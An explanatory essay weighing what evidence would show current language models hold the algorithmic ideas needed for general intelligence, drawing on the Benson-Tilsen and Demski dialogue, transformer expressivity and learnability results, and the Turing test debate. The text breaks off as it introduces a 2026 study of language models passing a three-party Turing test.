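# What evidence would show that current AI systems contain the algorithmic ideas needed for general intelligence

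## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. By early 2026, the leading AI systems could pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software from simple prompts and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 independent experts. Some researchers think these systems already contain the main algorithmic ideas that general intelligence requires. Others think the performance comes largely from absorbing human work and is weak evidence that the systems contain those ideas. An algorithmic idea is a general principle for computing or learning, such as search (working through possible options and keeping the best) or gradient descent (repeatedly making small changes to a system's numbers that reduce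 its errors).

Two AI safety researchers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), argued the point at length in a written dialogue. Demski had put the chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%. Benson-Tilsen could not see what justified so high a number, and after a good deal of back and forth he restated his own view as a numbered argument. In paraphrase:

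1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A piece of silicon does not implement those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel is not by default a bridge. So, before anyone looks at the evidence, general intelligence is probably a rather long way off.
3. There is no strong body of evidence that people have all or most of the ideas.
4. So people should hold a fairly uninformed view of when general intelligence will arrive, leaning somewhat towards earlier dates.
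5. An uninformed view spreads its probability over many years, which amounts to expecting a long wait.

Demski accepted that general intelligence needs several ideas and that silicon does not come with them, though he expected the ideas to be easier to find and thought that people's efforts to build general intelligence make success much more likely. He did not accept that it is therefore probably a long way off, and asked whether the same reasoning would put bridges a long way off too. He also disputed the premise about evidence, which Benson-Tilsen had guessed would be their main point of disagreement. Demski replied, "I can talk to my computer like I would a human." He suspected that both of them would count this as strong evidence if not for what Benson-Tilsen calls the "missing update", the idea that fluent conversation turned out to need less general intelligence than people had assumed.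 Benson-Tilsen answered that one can talk to the computer like a human in some respects but not others, and that the difference is important.

Demski replaced "general intelligence" with "superintelligence" when he answered the numbered argument, and conceded that the swap was not entirely safe. Some of the disagreement between the two men may therefore come from their use of different terms.

### General intelligence and doing many tasks

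Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagreed about what to call current systems. Demski wanted to keep using "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for the fairly general systems of 2025. He argued that language models are far more general than chess engines, route planners and all other AI systems ever built. Benson-Tilsen objected that half of their dispute was over whether current systems are generally intelligent at all, so calling them "AGI" assumed the answer. He proposed "LP25", for the learning programs of 2025.

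Demski's scale measures how many kinds of task a system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly uses "general-purpose AI" for systems that perform a variety of tasks rather than specialising in one. In the argument about missing ideas, general intelligence instead means the ability to understand and master unfamiliar domains, including ones that no teacher or training text has covered. Benson-Tilsen's earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, says more informally that the crucial step is to "figure out how to figure stuff out" and then use that knowledge to change the world on a large scale, as humanity has done.

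A system can have either property without the other. It might do ten thousand tasks because its training covered each of them, and its developer could add another by adding more examples, without the system ever having mastered anything unfamiliar. A small child can do rather few tasks but learns one new domain after another. Breadth is still relevant, because a separate explanation for each task becomes less believable as the number of tasks grows. But a count of tasks doesn't show how the system came to do them. The same safety report also describes current abilities as "jagged", meaning that systems succeed on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks.

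The ability to master unfamiliar domains is also a matter of degree. People fail in many new domains, or succeed only after years of work, so neither a single failure nor a single success shows whether a machine has general intelligence.

### How developers make a language model

A neural network consists of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and a large model has many billions of weights. Training adjusts the weights, which store what the model has learned.

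Developers begin with a huge body of text, most of it written by people. The network takes in the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, where a piece is a word or part of one. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Whatever helps the network predict text, such as the rules of grammar or the facts of chemistry, tends to end up in the weights without anyone writing it in. Demski thought this method could at best achieve whatever people can produce a lot of data for.

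The next stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses human preferences. People compare answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the training program adjusts the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. According to Demski, the model is then limited by what people can recognise as better rather than by what they can write. This limit is higher, since many readers can tell a good essay from a bad one without being able to write the good one. He added that the limit is lower than that in practice, because the second network learns human taste only partially and the raters often work in a hurry.

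Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with a program. The developer gathers problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts, writing out its steps. In the simplest version, which Demski describes, the developer keeps the attempts that reached a right answer and trains the model to reason more like that. Developers hope that habits that work on checkable problems will carry over to others. The model's performance is limited roughly by what people can test, and people can test performance far above their own.

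DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this method for a model it released in 2025. Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1* that good reasoning depends less on large-scale human annotation than on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later revised) describes how the model was trained. For a first version, R1-Zero, the company took a base model, DeepSeek-V3, skipped the usual training on worked examples, and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. A program checked the answers by matching the result or running the code. Guo and colleagues write that habits such as self-checking and reflection appeared to emerge on their own during this training. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. For the full R1, the company therefore alternated between training on examples and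 reinforcement learning, and added human-preference rewards only in a late phase, which shows that the order of the stages is not fixed.

R1-Zero is some evidence against the view that language models only copy. No person showed it how to solve the problems during the phase of training that used rewards, so any skill it gained then did not come from imitating new human solutions. But the base model had already been trained on a great deal of text in which people check their work and change their minds. The rewards may have created new habits or only made existing ones more frequent and better aimed, and a rise in correct answers is consistent with both.

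After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but the model can still learn from its current input. If a user gives it a few sentences in an invented code with their translations, it may translate the next sentence correctly. This is called in-context learning, and the model loses what it learned once the text is no longer in its input. Demski called some in-context learning impressive but expected it to stay more limited than what gradient descent can learn during training.

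A model can also write intermediate text, called its chain of thought, while working towards an answer. Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so the text serves as scratch paper. This technique has become a major source of improvement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the text-prediction stage and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in initial training.

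Many models also run inside ordinary software. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) calls this software the harness and defines an agentic system as a language model plus a harness. The harness builds the model's prompts, tracks the state of the task, calls external tools and runs a loop of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete. This complicates any claim about what "the model" can do. If a system solves a puzzle because a programmer wrote a loop that keeps notes and retries after each failure, some of the method came from the programmer.

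### Weighing an observation

Demski offers his observation about talking to his computer as evidence. Benson-Tilsen agrees with part of the observation but denies that it shows much. The standard tool for such a dispute is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose a tourist in Rome orders coffee in flawless Italian, and the waiter wonders whether she speaks the language or has memorized some phrases. Say a speaker would produce such an order 90% of the time and a phrase-learner 75% of the time (the figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.75, or 1.2. The waiter updates by multiplying his earlier odds by this ratio. If he began with odds of 1 to 4 that she speaks Italian, since most of his tourists do not, the odds are now 1.2 to 4, and his confidence has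 risen from 20% to about 23%. She then disputes an error in the bill, quickly and in detail. Perhaps 60% of speakers would do that, but only 1% of phrase-learners could. That ratio is 60, so the odds become 72 to 4, and the waiter should be about 95% sure that she speaks Italian.

The perfect coffee order barely changed his mind, because phrasebooks cover ordering coffee. If he learned that her phrasebook had a long chapter on disputing bills, the second observation would also become much weaker evidence. A language model's equivalent of the phrasebook is its training data, which is a large part of everything people have written, and outsiders seldom know exactly which part.

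### Three rival hypotheses

A likelihood ratio compares a hypothesis with an alternative, and people who talk past each other about AI often have different alternatives in mind. Three hypotheses cover most of the possibilities.

The ideas-present hypothesis is that current systems contain all or most of the algorithmic ideas needed for general intelligence, and that their remaining weaknesses come from too little size, data or tuning. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen reports meeting people who go further and say that language models are already general intelligences, near-human or better, and that there is very little they cannot do.

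The some-ideas hypothesis is that current AI systems have learned some general methods but lack at least one idea necessary for general intelligence, and that more training of the same kind will not supply it. A general method is a procedure that gives right answers across a whole class of problems, including cases unlike those in training.

According to the absorbed-work hypothesis, current AI systems perform tasks mainly by reproducing or recombining patterns in human examples, and they fail where those patterns give no guidance.

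Neither Demski nor Benson-Tilsen takes an extreme position in the dialogue. Demski described language models as mostly "crystallized" intelligence and a little bit "fluid", psychologists' terms for stored knowledge and the ability to reason through something new. He also wrote that if nothing changed by mid-2030 except the size of training runs, which he expected to grow 568-fold, he would give superintelligence no more than a 10% chance by then. That places him closer to the some-ideas hypothesis than his optimism suggests, though he thinks the missing pieces are easy to find. Benson-Tilsen holds the absorbed-work hypothesis with a small concession. He objected when Demski attributed to him the view that the models have no fluid intelligence at all, and allowed a trained model a tiny but nonzero amount and the whole training setup somewhat more. He thinks the setup has a large and fairly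 general ability to distil human data, but he denies that distillation is general intelligence.

All three hypotheses predict strong performance where human examples are plentiful, so a high score there has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Their predictions differ on unfamiliar material. If the ideas are present, a system should make progress in new domains given time and ordinary engineering. If only some are present, it should do well on certain kinds of novelty and keep failing on others in a recognisable way. If its performance is mostly absorbed from human work, it should get worse as human examples become scarcer.

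Both sides can explain away evidence against them, though. Demski complained that a skeptic can keep redefining creativity as whatever AI has not yet done, so that no success ever counts. A believer can just as easily blame any failure on poor training. Demski came close to doing this himself. He had found language models excellent as an interactive textbook on category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but prone to basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a somewhat novel way. One explanation he offered was that the models answer too quickly, without reasoning step by step, and that a different sort of training would probably fix this. He may be right, but the explanation can't be tested until someone says what a better-trained model would be able to do.

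### Consciousness and dates

Whether a language model has experiences is a separate question. A system could in principle have either experiences or the ability to master unfamiliar domains without the other. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise discuss consciousness separately from linguistic understanding, spatial cognition, the understanding of other minds and self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen does not mention consciousness in any of the argument's five steps.

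The date when general intelligence will arrive is harder to set aside, because the argument ends in a claim about dates. But the date depends on much more than which ideas we already have. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen says that he has no idea how many people will be doing original research on the problem in 15 years, and that this is largely a social question. Demski says that spending on computing clusters cannot keep growing at its current pace beyond 2030 unless something extreme happens. He also argues that systems with little creativity of their own could speed up human researchers enough for the humans to find what is missing. So a person can consistently believe that the ideas are missing but will arrive soon, or that they are present but the money will run out before anyone builds a large enough system. By the end of the dialogue,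 Demski had lowered his estimate from about 50% to about 30% after considering how many new training techniques the field would still need, and whether they would arrive before the money for scaling ran short around 2028.

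## What an algorithmic idea is and where an AI system could hold one

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen explains algorithmic ideas mostly by listing examples, including gradient descent, search, recombination, probability distributions and universal computation. Recombination makes new candidates out of parts of old ones, as sexual reproduction does with genes. A probability distribution gives every possibility a number, which lets a system quantify its uncertainty and how much it revises its estimates. Universal computation is the principle that a single machine can carry out any computation, given the right program.

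Each of these is a way of computing or learning that works in many domains. A chess opening and the boiling point of lead are useful to know, but neither is an algorithmic idea. The ideas on the list differ greatly in how much they tell us about how to build a general intelligence. Benson-Tilsen's example in the dialogue is universal computation. Learning that general intelligence will be a computer program was progress for people who had no concept of a program, but it leaves almost everything about the program unknown. He thinks the same holds for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Even if every part of the first general intelligence turned out to be a deep network, someone who understood deep learning very well could still have no idea how to build it.

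### Does AlphaZero contain self-play?

Self-play means learning by playing against yourself. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way, starting with only the rules. Self-play gave it an unlimited supply of games, and because its opponent improved as fast as it did, the games were always about the right difficulty. Evolution arguably produced minds in a similar way, through competition between animals, so researchers may already have one of the ideas behind that process.

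Benson-Tilsen doubts this, saying that the self-play of evolution and of human children is much richer, and contains more structural ideas, than a program playing a game against its own copy. DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaZero the board, the legal moves and the definition of winning, and it has no way to discover that a different game would teach it more. Two children playing shop make up the game themselves. They decide what is for sale, argue about whether leaves count as money, and change the game when it gets boring. In evolution, too, the contest keeps changing, since prey that can't outrun a faster predator may survive by hiding instead.

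AlphaZero contains a narrow form of self-play, which is weak evidence that anyone has the general form. Similarly, a system with some kind of memory may not have the kind that general intelligence needs, and the same is true of learning to learn and other ingredients that people propose as the last missing piece.

A skeptic can also abuse this argument by calling any working version of an idea watered-down. Benson-Tilsen doesn't name the extra structural ideas that children's play contains, and until somebody does, nobody can check whether a newer system has them. A testable version of his claim might be that a system with general self-play would invent its own games and get better at other things by playing them.

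### Four places to look

An AI system could hold an idea in its architecture, its training procedure, its learned weights, or the harness that runs the model and the chain of thought the model writes during the run. Architecture here means the fixed layout of the network, which its designers choose before training. Benson-Tilsen uses "Architecture", with a capital letter, much more broadly, for the training setup, the code and the trained model together.

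AlphaZero shows why it matters which part of a system someone means when they say it contains an idea. Self-play is in AlphaZero's training procedure. Once training is over, the program can beat a grandmaster without playing itself again, and it could not use self-play to learn a game that its programmers had not set up. Search is in hand-written code that looks ahead through moves and replies, which is the nearest thing AlphaZero has to a harness. The weights encode which moves deserve attention and who is likely to win from a given position. The architecture contains the assumption that a pattern of pieces means much the same thing anywhere on the board. The whole program searches, but it is far from obvious that the network by itself does. Without the hand-written code, the network still picks reasonable moves from a single evaluation of the position, but it plays much worse.

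Language models raise the same question about gradient descent. Every developer uses it in training, so the training procedure contains the idea. But the model a user talks to has fixed weights, so it does not learn from the conversation by gradient descent. The claim that AI has a powerful general learning method can therefore be true of a company's training run but false of the product it sells. Some people think the main missing idea is continual learning, which would let a system keep learning while in use.

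Where a system holds an idea also affects how widely the idea applies. A retry loop in the harness runs only where a programmer arranged for it, but a model that has learned from training when to abandon an approach and try another may do so in situations no programmer foresaw.

### What a transformer can compute

Someone who says that a neural network "can do" long division may mean that some setting of its weights would make it carry out long division correctly, in which case the network can *express* the algorithm. They may instead mean that training would produce such a setting, or that it has already done so in a particular model. Much of the theory of language models concerns only what they can express.

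Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. For each piece of text, the network scores the other pieces it has access to for relevance and uses the scores to take a weighted average of the information at those positions. Each layer does this for all positions at once, and the layers run one after another. The number of layers is fixed, so the model performs the same number of rounds of computation before it produces its next piece of text, however long the input is.

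In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. The circuits may grow wider, but only moderately, as the input gets longer, and some of their components may output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold. The limit comes from how much transformers do in parallel, which is also what makes them practical to train at enormous scale. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore expect any architecture that scales equally well to have similar limits.

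Some simple puzzles probably lie outside TC⁰. One example is finding the final order of five different cups in a row after a long list of swaps, each between two cups. The natural method is to make the swaps one at a time, so the number of steps grows with the list. If a widely believed conjecture about TC⁰ is true, no fixed number of parallel rounds is enough for lists of every length.

A chain of thought removes the difficulty. The model can write down the order of the cups after each swap and work from what it has written. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much this helps. Their result depends on how many intermediate steps the model may write for an input of length n:

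| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (logarithmic in n), so at most slightly more than with no steps |
| About n | Any process with a fixed number of possible states, like the cups, but nothing that needs more than about n units of memory |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in a time bounded by some fixed power of n |

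Most of the table follows from one chain of inclusions. Write CoT(t(n)) for the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate steps. Then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

The left half means that if a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape) can solve a problem in t(n) steps, a transformer can solve it with t(n) steps of writing. The right half limits the memory that any such problem can need. Merrill and Sabharwal prove the left half by constructing such a transformer. Each piece of text it writes records one step of the Turing machine: the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer never stores the whole tape. To read the symbol at a position, it uses attention to find the most recent record of writing there. With no limit on the number of steps,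 a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

So a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can express universal computation, one of the ideas on Benson-Tilsen's list. It can also express whatever algorithm general intelligence requires, if that algorithm can run on a computer. But the same is true of a 1985 home computer with enough memory, and nobody thinks it contains the ideas needed for general intelligence.

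Merrill and Sabharwal chose the weights in their construction by hand. They also assumed an idealised form of attention, a slightly unusual way of rescaling the network's internal numbers, and arithmetic that becomes more precise as the text gets longer. They warn that their positive results don't directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well. Their negative results do apply to learning, because if no weights would let a transformer solve a problem, training can't produce them.

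### What training finds

Parity is a very simple problem that shows how large the gap can be between what a transformer can express and what it can learn. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the answer is whether the number of ones is odd. Parity is in TC⁰, so the limit on transformers that answer immediately does not rule it out, and theorists have built transformers that compute it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes an early construction that labelled each position with a number that depended on the length of the whole input. Language models usually process text from left to right, so most positions have no access to that length.

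Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, tried to train small four-layer transformers on parity, using up to 65,536 examples. Even on eight-digit strings with the largest training set, the networks got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their training examples right, and guessing would get about half. Because there are only 256 such strings, a network of this kind could store the answers in a table, so the researchers concluded that the obstacle was the training.

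*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) offers an explanation. In parity, changing any single digit changes the answer. Given long enough inputs, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely has many inputs where no single-digit change affects the output, and trained transformers show the same tendency. The paper concludes that transformers cannot learn parity for long enough inputs. The same proof covers the function that just reports the first digit, so the result may apply only to inputs much longer than any that matter in practice.

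Parity was one of 19 tasks that Altabaa and colleagues used to test seven theories of what transformers can do. When they used membership in TC⁰ to predict that a task is easy, 17 of the 19 counted as easy, but the predictions matched what the small networks learned on 10 tasks. Across all seven theories, predictions of difficulty were much more reliable than predictions of ease, which usually rest on constructions like Merrill and Sabharwal's.

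The evidence on bracket matching is less one-sided. With only one kind of bracket, a network can keep count of how many are open, although Demski had called it obvious that a transformer many times the size of the human brain could not match parentheses beyond some depth. Training can find a general method for this task, but it rarely does. Altabaa and colleagues trained 27 versions of their networks on it, five times each, with inputs of size 32 or less. One of the 135 runs produced a network that still worked at size 256.

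Whether training finds an algorithm also depends on the feedback the network gets. The small networks failed to learn to check whether a given connection appears in a list of connections when the researchers gave feedback only on the final answer. They could learn the task when the researchers gave feedback on every connection in the list.

Multiplication is another example. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) argues that transformers fail to multiply multi-digit numbers because standard training does not push them to connect digits that are far apart. A model trained with implicit chain of thought, which starts with written intermediate steps and gradually removes them, did learn the right connections.

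*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distance between the digits is an illusion created by writing the numbers in a line. If you arrange the products of single digits in a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 adjustable numbers is enough. But the insight into how multiplication works is now in the grid, which a person designed, so the network has much less left to find.

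None of this proves that the ideas behind general intelligence are hard to learn. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) surveys work on composed functions, where the output of one step is the input of the next. Transformers can express these functions easily but have repeatedly had trouble learning them in experiments. According to the paper, though, the theoretical results typically show only that some worst-case function in a large class is hard to learn, not how hard it is to learn a particular function that somebody cares about.

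Large language models differ from small networks. Altabaa and colleagues gave most of their tasks to five commercial models, with reasoning switched off so that the models had to answer at once. The models succeeded reliably on only two tasks, and failed on longer versions of some that the small networks had learned, such as deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of the tasks, including parity, up to the largest size tried, 128. This is evidence that training gave GPT-5, at least, a habit of working through a list step by step, which it can use in its chain of thought but not when it answers at once. People demonstrate this habit in writing all the time, so the result does not show whether training also produces methods that nobody has written down. To establish what a model has learned, researchers need to test its behaviour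 carefully or look inside the network, where they have already identified a few algorithms.

### Whether the data select the ideas

Benson-Tilsen anticipated the argument that a sufficiently large network surely has room for a circuit that does the important thing. He replied that this is beside the point, because the dispute is about what today's whole setup produces, not about the best possible circuit of a given size. The results on parity support him, since four layers are enough for a circuit that computes parity, but training didn't find one.

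He then considered a better reply, that the training data might contain the core algorithms clearly enough for a network to learn them. He agreed that this would matter a great deal if true, but he saw no reason to believe it. Nearly all mathematicians publish a cleaned-up result and leave out how they got there, including the many small failed attempts and the instincts that cut them short. He regards the few who wrote about how mathematical discovery works, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, as exceptions. He also thinks that people could not write down most of this process if they tried, since introspection does not reveal it.

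Demski accepted the standard this implies, which is that the ideas have to be "available for selection, and selected for", meaning that the network must be able to represent them and the data must favour them. He added that one can partly make up for the other, so an idea that is easy to represent needs less support from the data. He also agreed that text reveals little about how its authors' minds work, but he expected more of the same kind of work to overcome this. Both men saw this question as a likely root of their disagreement.

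Demski's case is stronger for models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards than for models trained only to imitate text. With reinforcement learning, the model produces its own false starts, so training can shape the process of discovery even if nobody ever wrote it down. Demski expects that a model trained this way to prove theorems will eventually have to invent new abstractions as it works. But the two conditions still apply. Training can strengthen a way of thinking only if the model already sometimes uses it and it works better than simpler tricks on problems that a program can check.

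### Bridges and evolution

Benson-Tilsen says his view rests fundamentally on his prior, meaning how likely he thinks it is that current AI has what general intelligence needs before he looks at any particular system. He illustrates this with a comparison to a pile of steel. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he argues that a bridge carries weight because someone worked out how to make it do so, not because nobody can see what would stop it. He is responding to people who sometimes tell him that general intelligence could arrive at any time because the old obstacles have gone.

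The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that things that grow often succeed unless something stops them. Animal breeders, for example, get results without understanding genetics. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders select from genes that evolution has already refined over a very long time, whereas AI developers start with networks that contain nothing comparable. Whether that reply works again depends on the training data. Human writing is also highly refined, and if it carries enough of how people think, AI developers are in a similar position to the breeders.

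Benson-Tilsen agreed with Demski that people's efforts to build this bridge make it vastly more likely to be built, and probably sooner. He still thought that to predict success within a few years, you would need to know what the first bridge requires, and ideally to have seen its core elements work. I think he is right, but the same requirement limits his own argument. The pile of steel shows that the ideas don't come automatically, but not how many there are or how many we already have. Nick Tarleton, commenting on the earlier post, likewise asked where such a strong prior came from, and suggested that a clever way of training continuously might be enough with little new conceptual progress.

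Evolution provides a little more evidence, because it did produce general intelligence. Benson-Tilsen emphasises how much work that took, since evolution searched over many kinds of change for a very long time, with feedback on how well a whole mind grew and functioned. Max H, another commenter on the post, instead calls evolution an extremely dumb process, hampered by biological constraints that human designers don't share. He argues that if evolution solved every problem on the way to general intelligence by brute force, there can't be very many separate, very hard problems. He regards language models as evidence that people can solve at least some of them much faster than evolution did.

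Max H is right that evolution puts an upper limit on the difficulty of building general intelligence, but the limit is extremely loose. Benson-Tilsen expects people to build it about a million times faster than evolution did. That means about 4,000 years if you count from the origin of life, roughly 4 billion years ago, or about six years if you count from when the human and chimpanzee lines separated, perhaps 6 million years ago. Evolution's success on Earth also doesn't show how often such a search succeeds, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it did.

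Evolution also had the advantage of selecting over whole lifetimes, so it could favor a genetic change that slightly alters how a brain develops even if the benefit appeared only after 20 years. AI training mostly rewards short tasks, and developers test their ideas in small training runs before paying for big ones. Benson-Tilsen concludes that AI research will be much faster than evolution at finding ideas whose benefits appear quickly but will tend to miss the others, so its systems will have oddly unbalanced abilities. Demski agreed with all of this.

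One could try to simulate evolution on a computer. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this would work with enough computing power, but he expects early attempts to stop making progress because the shortcuts that make the simulation feasible would also remove some of what made real evolution creative.

Demski was surprised by how much recent AI progress came from simply making systems bigger, and he became more skeptical that the field needs deep, once-a-century insights. He also thinks the choice of method has mattered less than doing it well. In his view, genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution, do about as well as deep learning when people put similar ingenuity and computing power into them. He thinks AI research has long had more ideas than people to implement them, and that a professor's vision sometimes takes 30 years of students' work to carry out. If so, the missing ideas may already be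 in the literature, even though no working system contains them.

In a 2023 comment, Vladimir Nesov argued that this kind of progress should continue as long as experts have new parts to build experiments from, because they can then find a simple, revealing experiment by intuition, without much theory. At the time, larger models kept supplying new parts. If no new parts appear for a while and people have tried most of the obvious combinations, further tinkering becomes less promising and researchers need a better understanding. This argument seems to me more useful than the steel or evolution argument, because we can tell from it what would change the estimate.

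### The bitter lesson

People who expect general intelligence to require few new ideas often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that AI programs with built-in human knowledge of a domain had repeatedly been outperformed by general methods, such as search and learning, that improve as computers get faster. Some readers conclude that computing power matters rather than clever algorithms.

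Benson-Tilsen points out that this does not follow, because somebody still has to come up with the general methods. In the dialogue, he says that the bitter lesson indicates what sort of idea to look for. Researchers no longer need to design vision filters by hand, but they may still need to discover highly abstract facts about how learning and feedback should work.

The essay gives Demski's side some support. If intelligence needs a modest number of general methods, rather than thousands of pieces of hand-built knowledge that would take people a very long time to supply, the list of missing ideas could be short. But a short list can contain an item that takes decades to find, and Sutton's history doesn't show which items are left. It also doesn't show that specialised designs fail at their own tasks. The multiplication network with 321 adjustable numbers succeeds at multiplication, and can't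 do anything else, because a person built the structure of multiplication into it.

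## What fluent conversation shows

People also look at what today's systems do, because theorems about what networks can compute and learn do not establish which ideas those systems contain. Demski offered conversation as his evidence, and philosophers had already been arguing for 75 years about how much it could show.

### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, because it depends on what people mean by "machine" and "think". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version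 researchers usually run today, known as the Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

Typing hides the players' voices and bodies but lets the interrogator ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions included an addition problem, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet.

Turing also considered the worry that a machine might only be parroting. He pointed out that examiners already deal with this problem in oral exams by asking follow-up questions. He imagined a machine that has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day," which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Someone who had only memorized the poem could hardly have prepared for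 both questions.

Passing Turing's imitation game counts as evidence, but failing it proves little because, as Turing accepted, a machine might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. People often mistake this forecast for a pass mark.

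### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test without any intelligence. If the test lasts an hour, the number of conversations two people could type is enormous but finite. Block imagined programmers who list them all and keep those in which the second speaker's lines make sense. Each time the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line.

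Block thought this machine was obviously no more intelligent than a toaster, because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are. He knew that nobody could build the machine, but his argument was about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only had to be possible in principle.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied by considering only machines that could fit in the physical universe. He treated the test as an interactive proof, an idea from theoretical computer science in which a questioner keeps asking unpredictable questions until a cheat would be extremely unlikely to have answered them all correctly. Block's table needs a stored reply for every series of messages the judge might send, and the number of series multiplies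 with each message. Shieber compared this growth with the amount of information the universe can hold and concluded that no physically possible table could pass a test of any reasonable length.

A rough calculation shows that the table becomes too large to store after only a few messages. Suppose a judge sends four messages of 60 characters each in five minutes. By a classic estimate, English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible messages. The judge could then send about 2²⁴⁰, or 10⁷², plausible series of messages, far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth. With 11 messages in 15 minutes, the number rises to about 10¹⁹⁹, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

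Shieber's reply lets us ignore Block's rival explanation when we ask what a pass would be evidence of, because what that explanation describes cannot exist. The reply doesn't refute Block's claim about the concept of intelligence.

However, the calculation depends on the judge being hard to predict. If every judge opened with "hi, how are you" and then asked about the weekend, a modest lookup table could supply many of the replies. A test therefore rules out memorized conversations only to the extent that judges use their freedom to ask about anything.

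### What remains without the table

A machine that passes a long and varied test must compute its replies from something far smaller than a list of conversations. Meta's language model LLaMa-3.1-405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, these hold less than 10¹³ bits, which is too little to store such a list, so the model cannot be Block's machine.

But there are many ways to produce a huge number of sentences from a small store of words and patterns, and most of them fall well short of general intelligence. A tourist who has memorized the Italian for "Where is the ...?" and 500 nouns can ask 500 questions. If she also knows a pattern with two gaps, she can produce up to 250,000 sentences, nearly all of which she has never heard. She has learned a little grammar and isn't using a table of sentences, but she might not understand the replies.

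Excluding the table therefore does not rule out any of the three hypotheses about current AI systems. Even the absorbed-work hypothesis does not require a system to store whole conversations, because a system can recombine patterns in human writing, from spelling to the way an argument usually goes.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* and later work on chain of thought don't narrow this down either. They show the limits of what a transformer could compute, but a compact conversational program could be almost anything within those limits.

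### Judges can no longer pick out the machine

For decades no program passed a properly run Turing test, and in earlier three-party tests of language models, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026) reported the first clear passes in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers, who took turns as the judge and the human witness. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

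Three of the four machines were language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and LLaMa-3.1-405B. The fourth was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. Jones and Bergen included it to check that the judges could catch a weak program.

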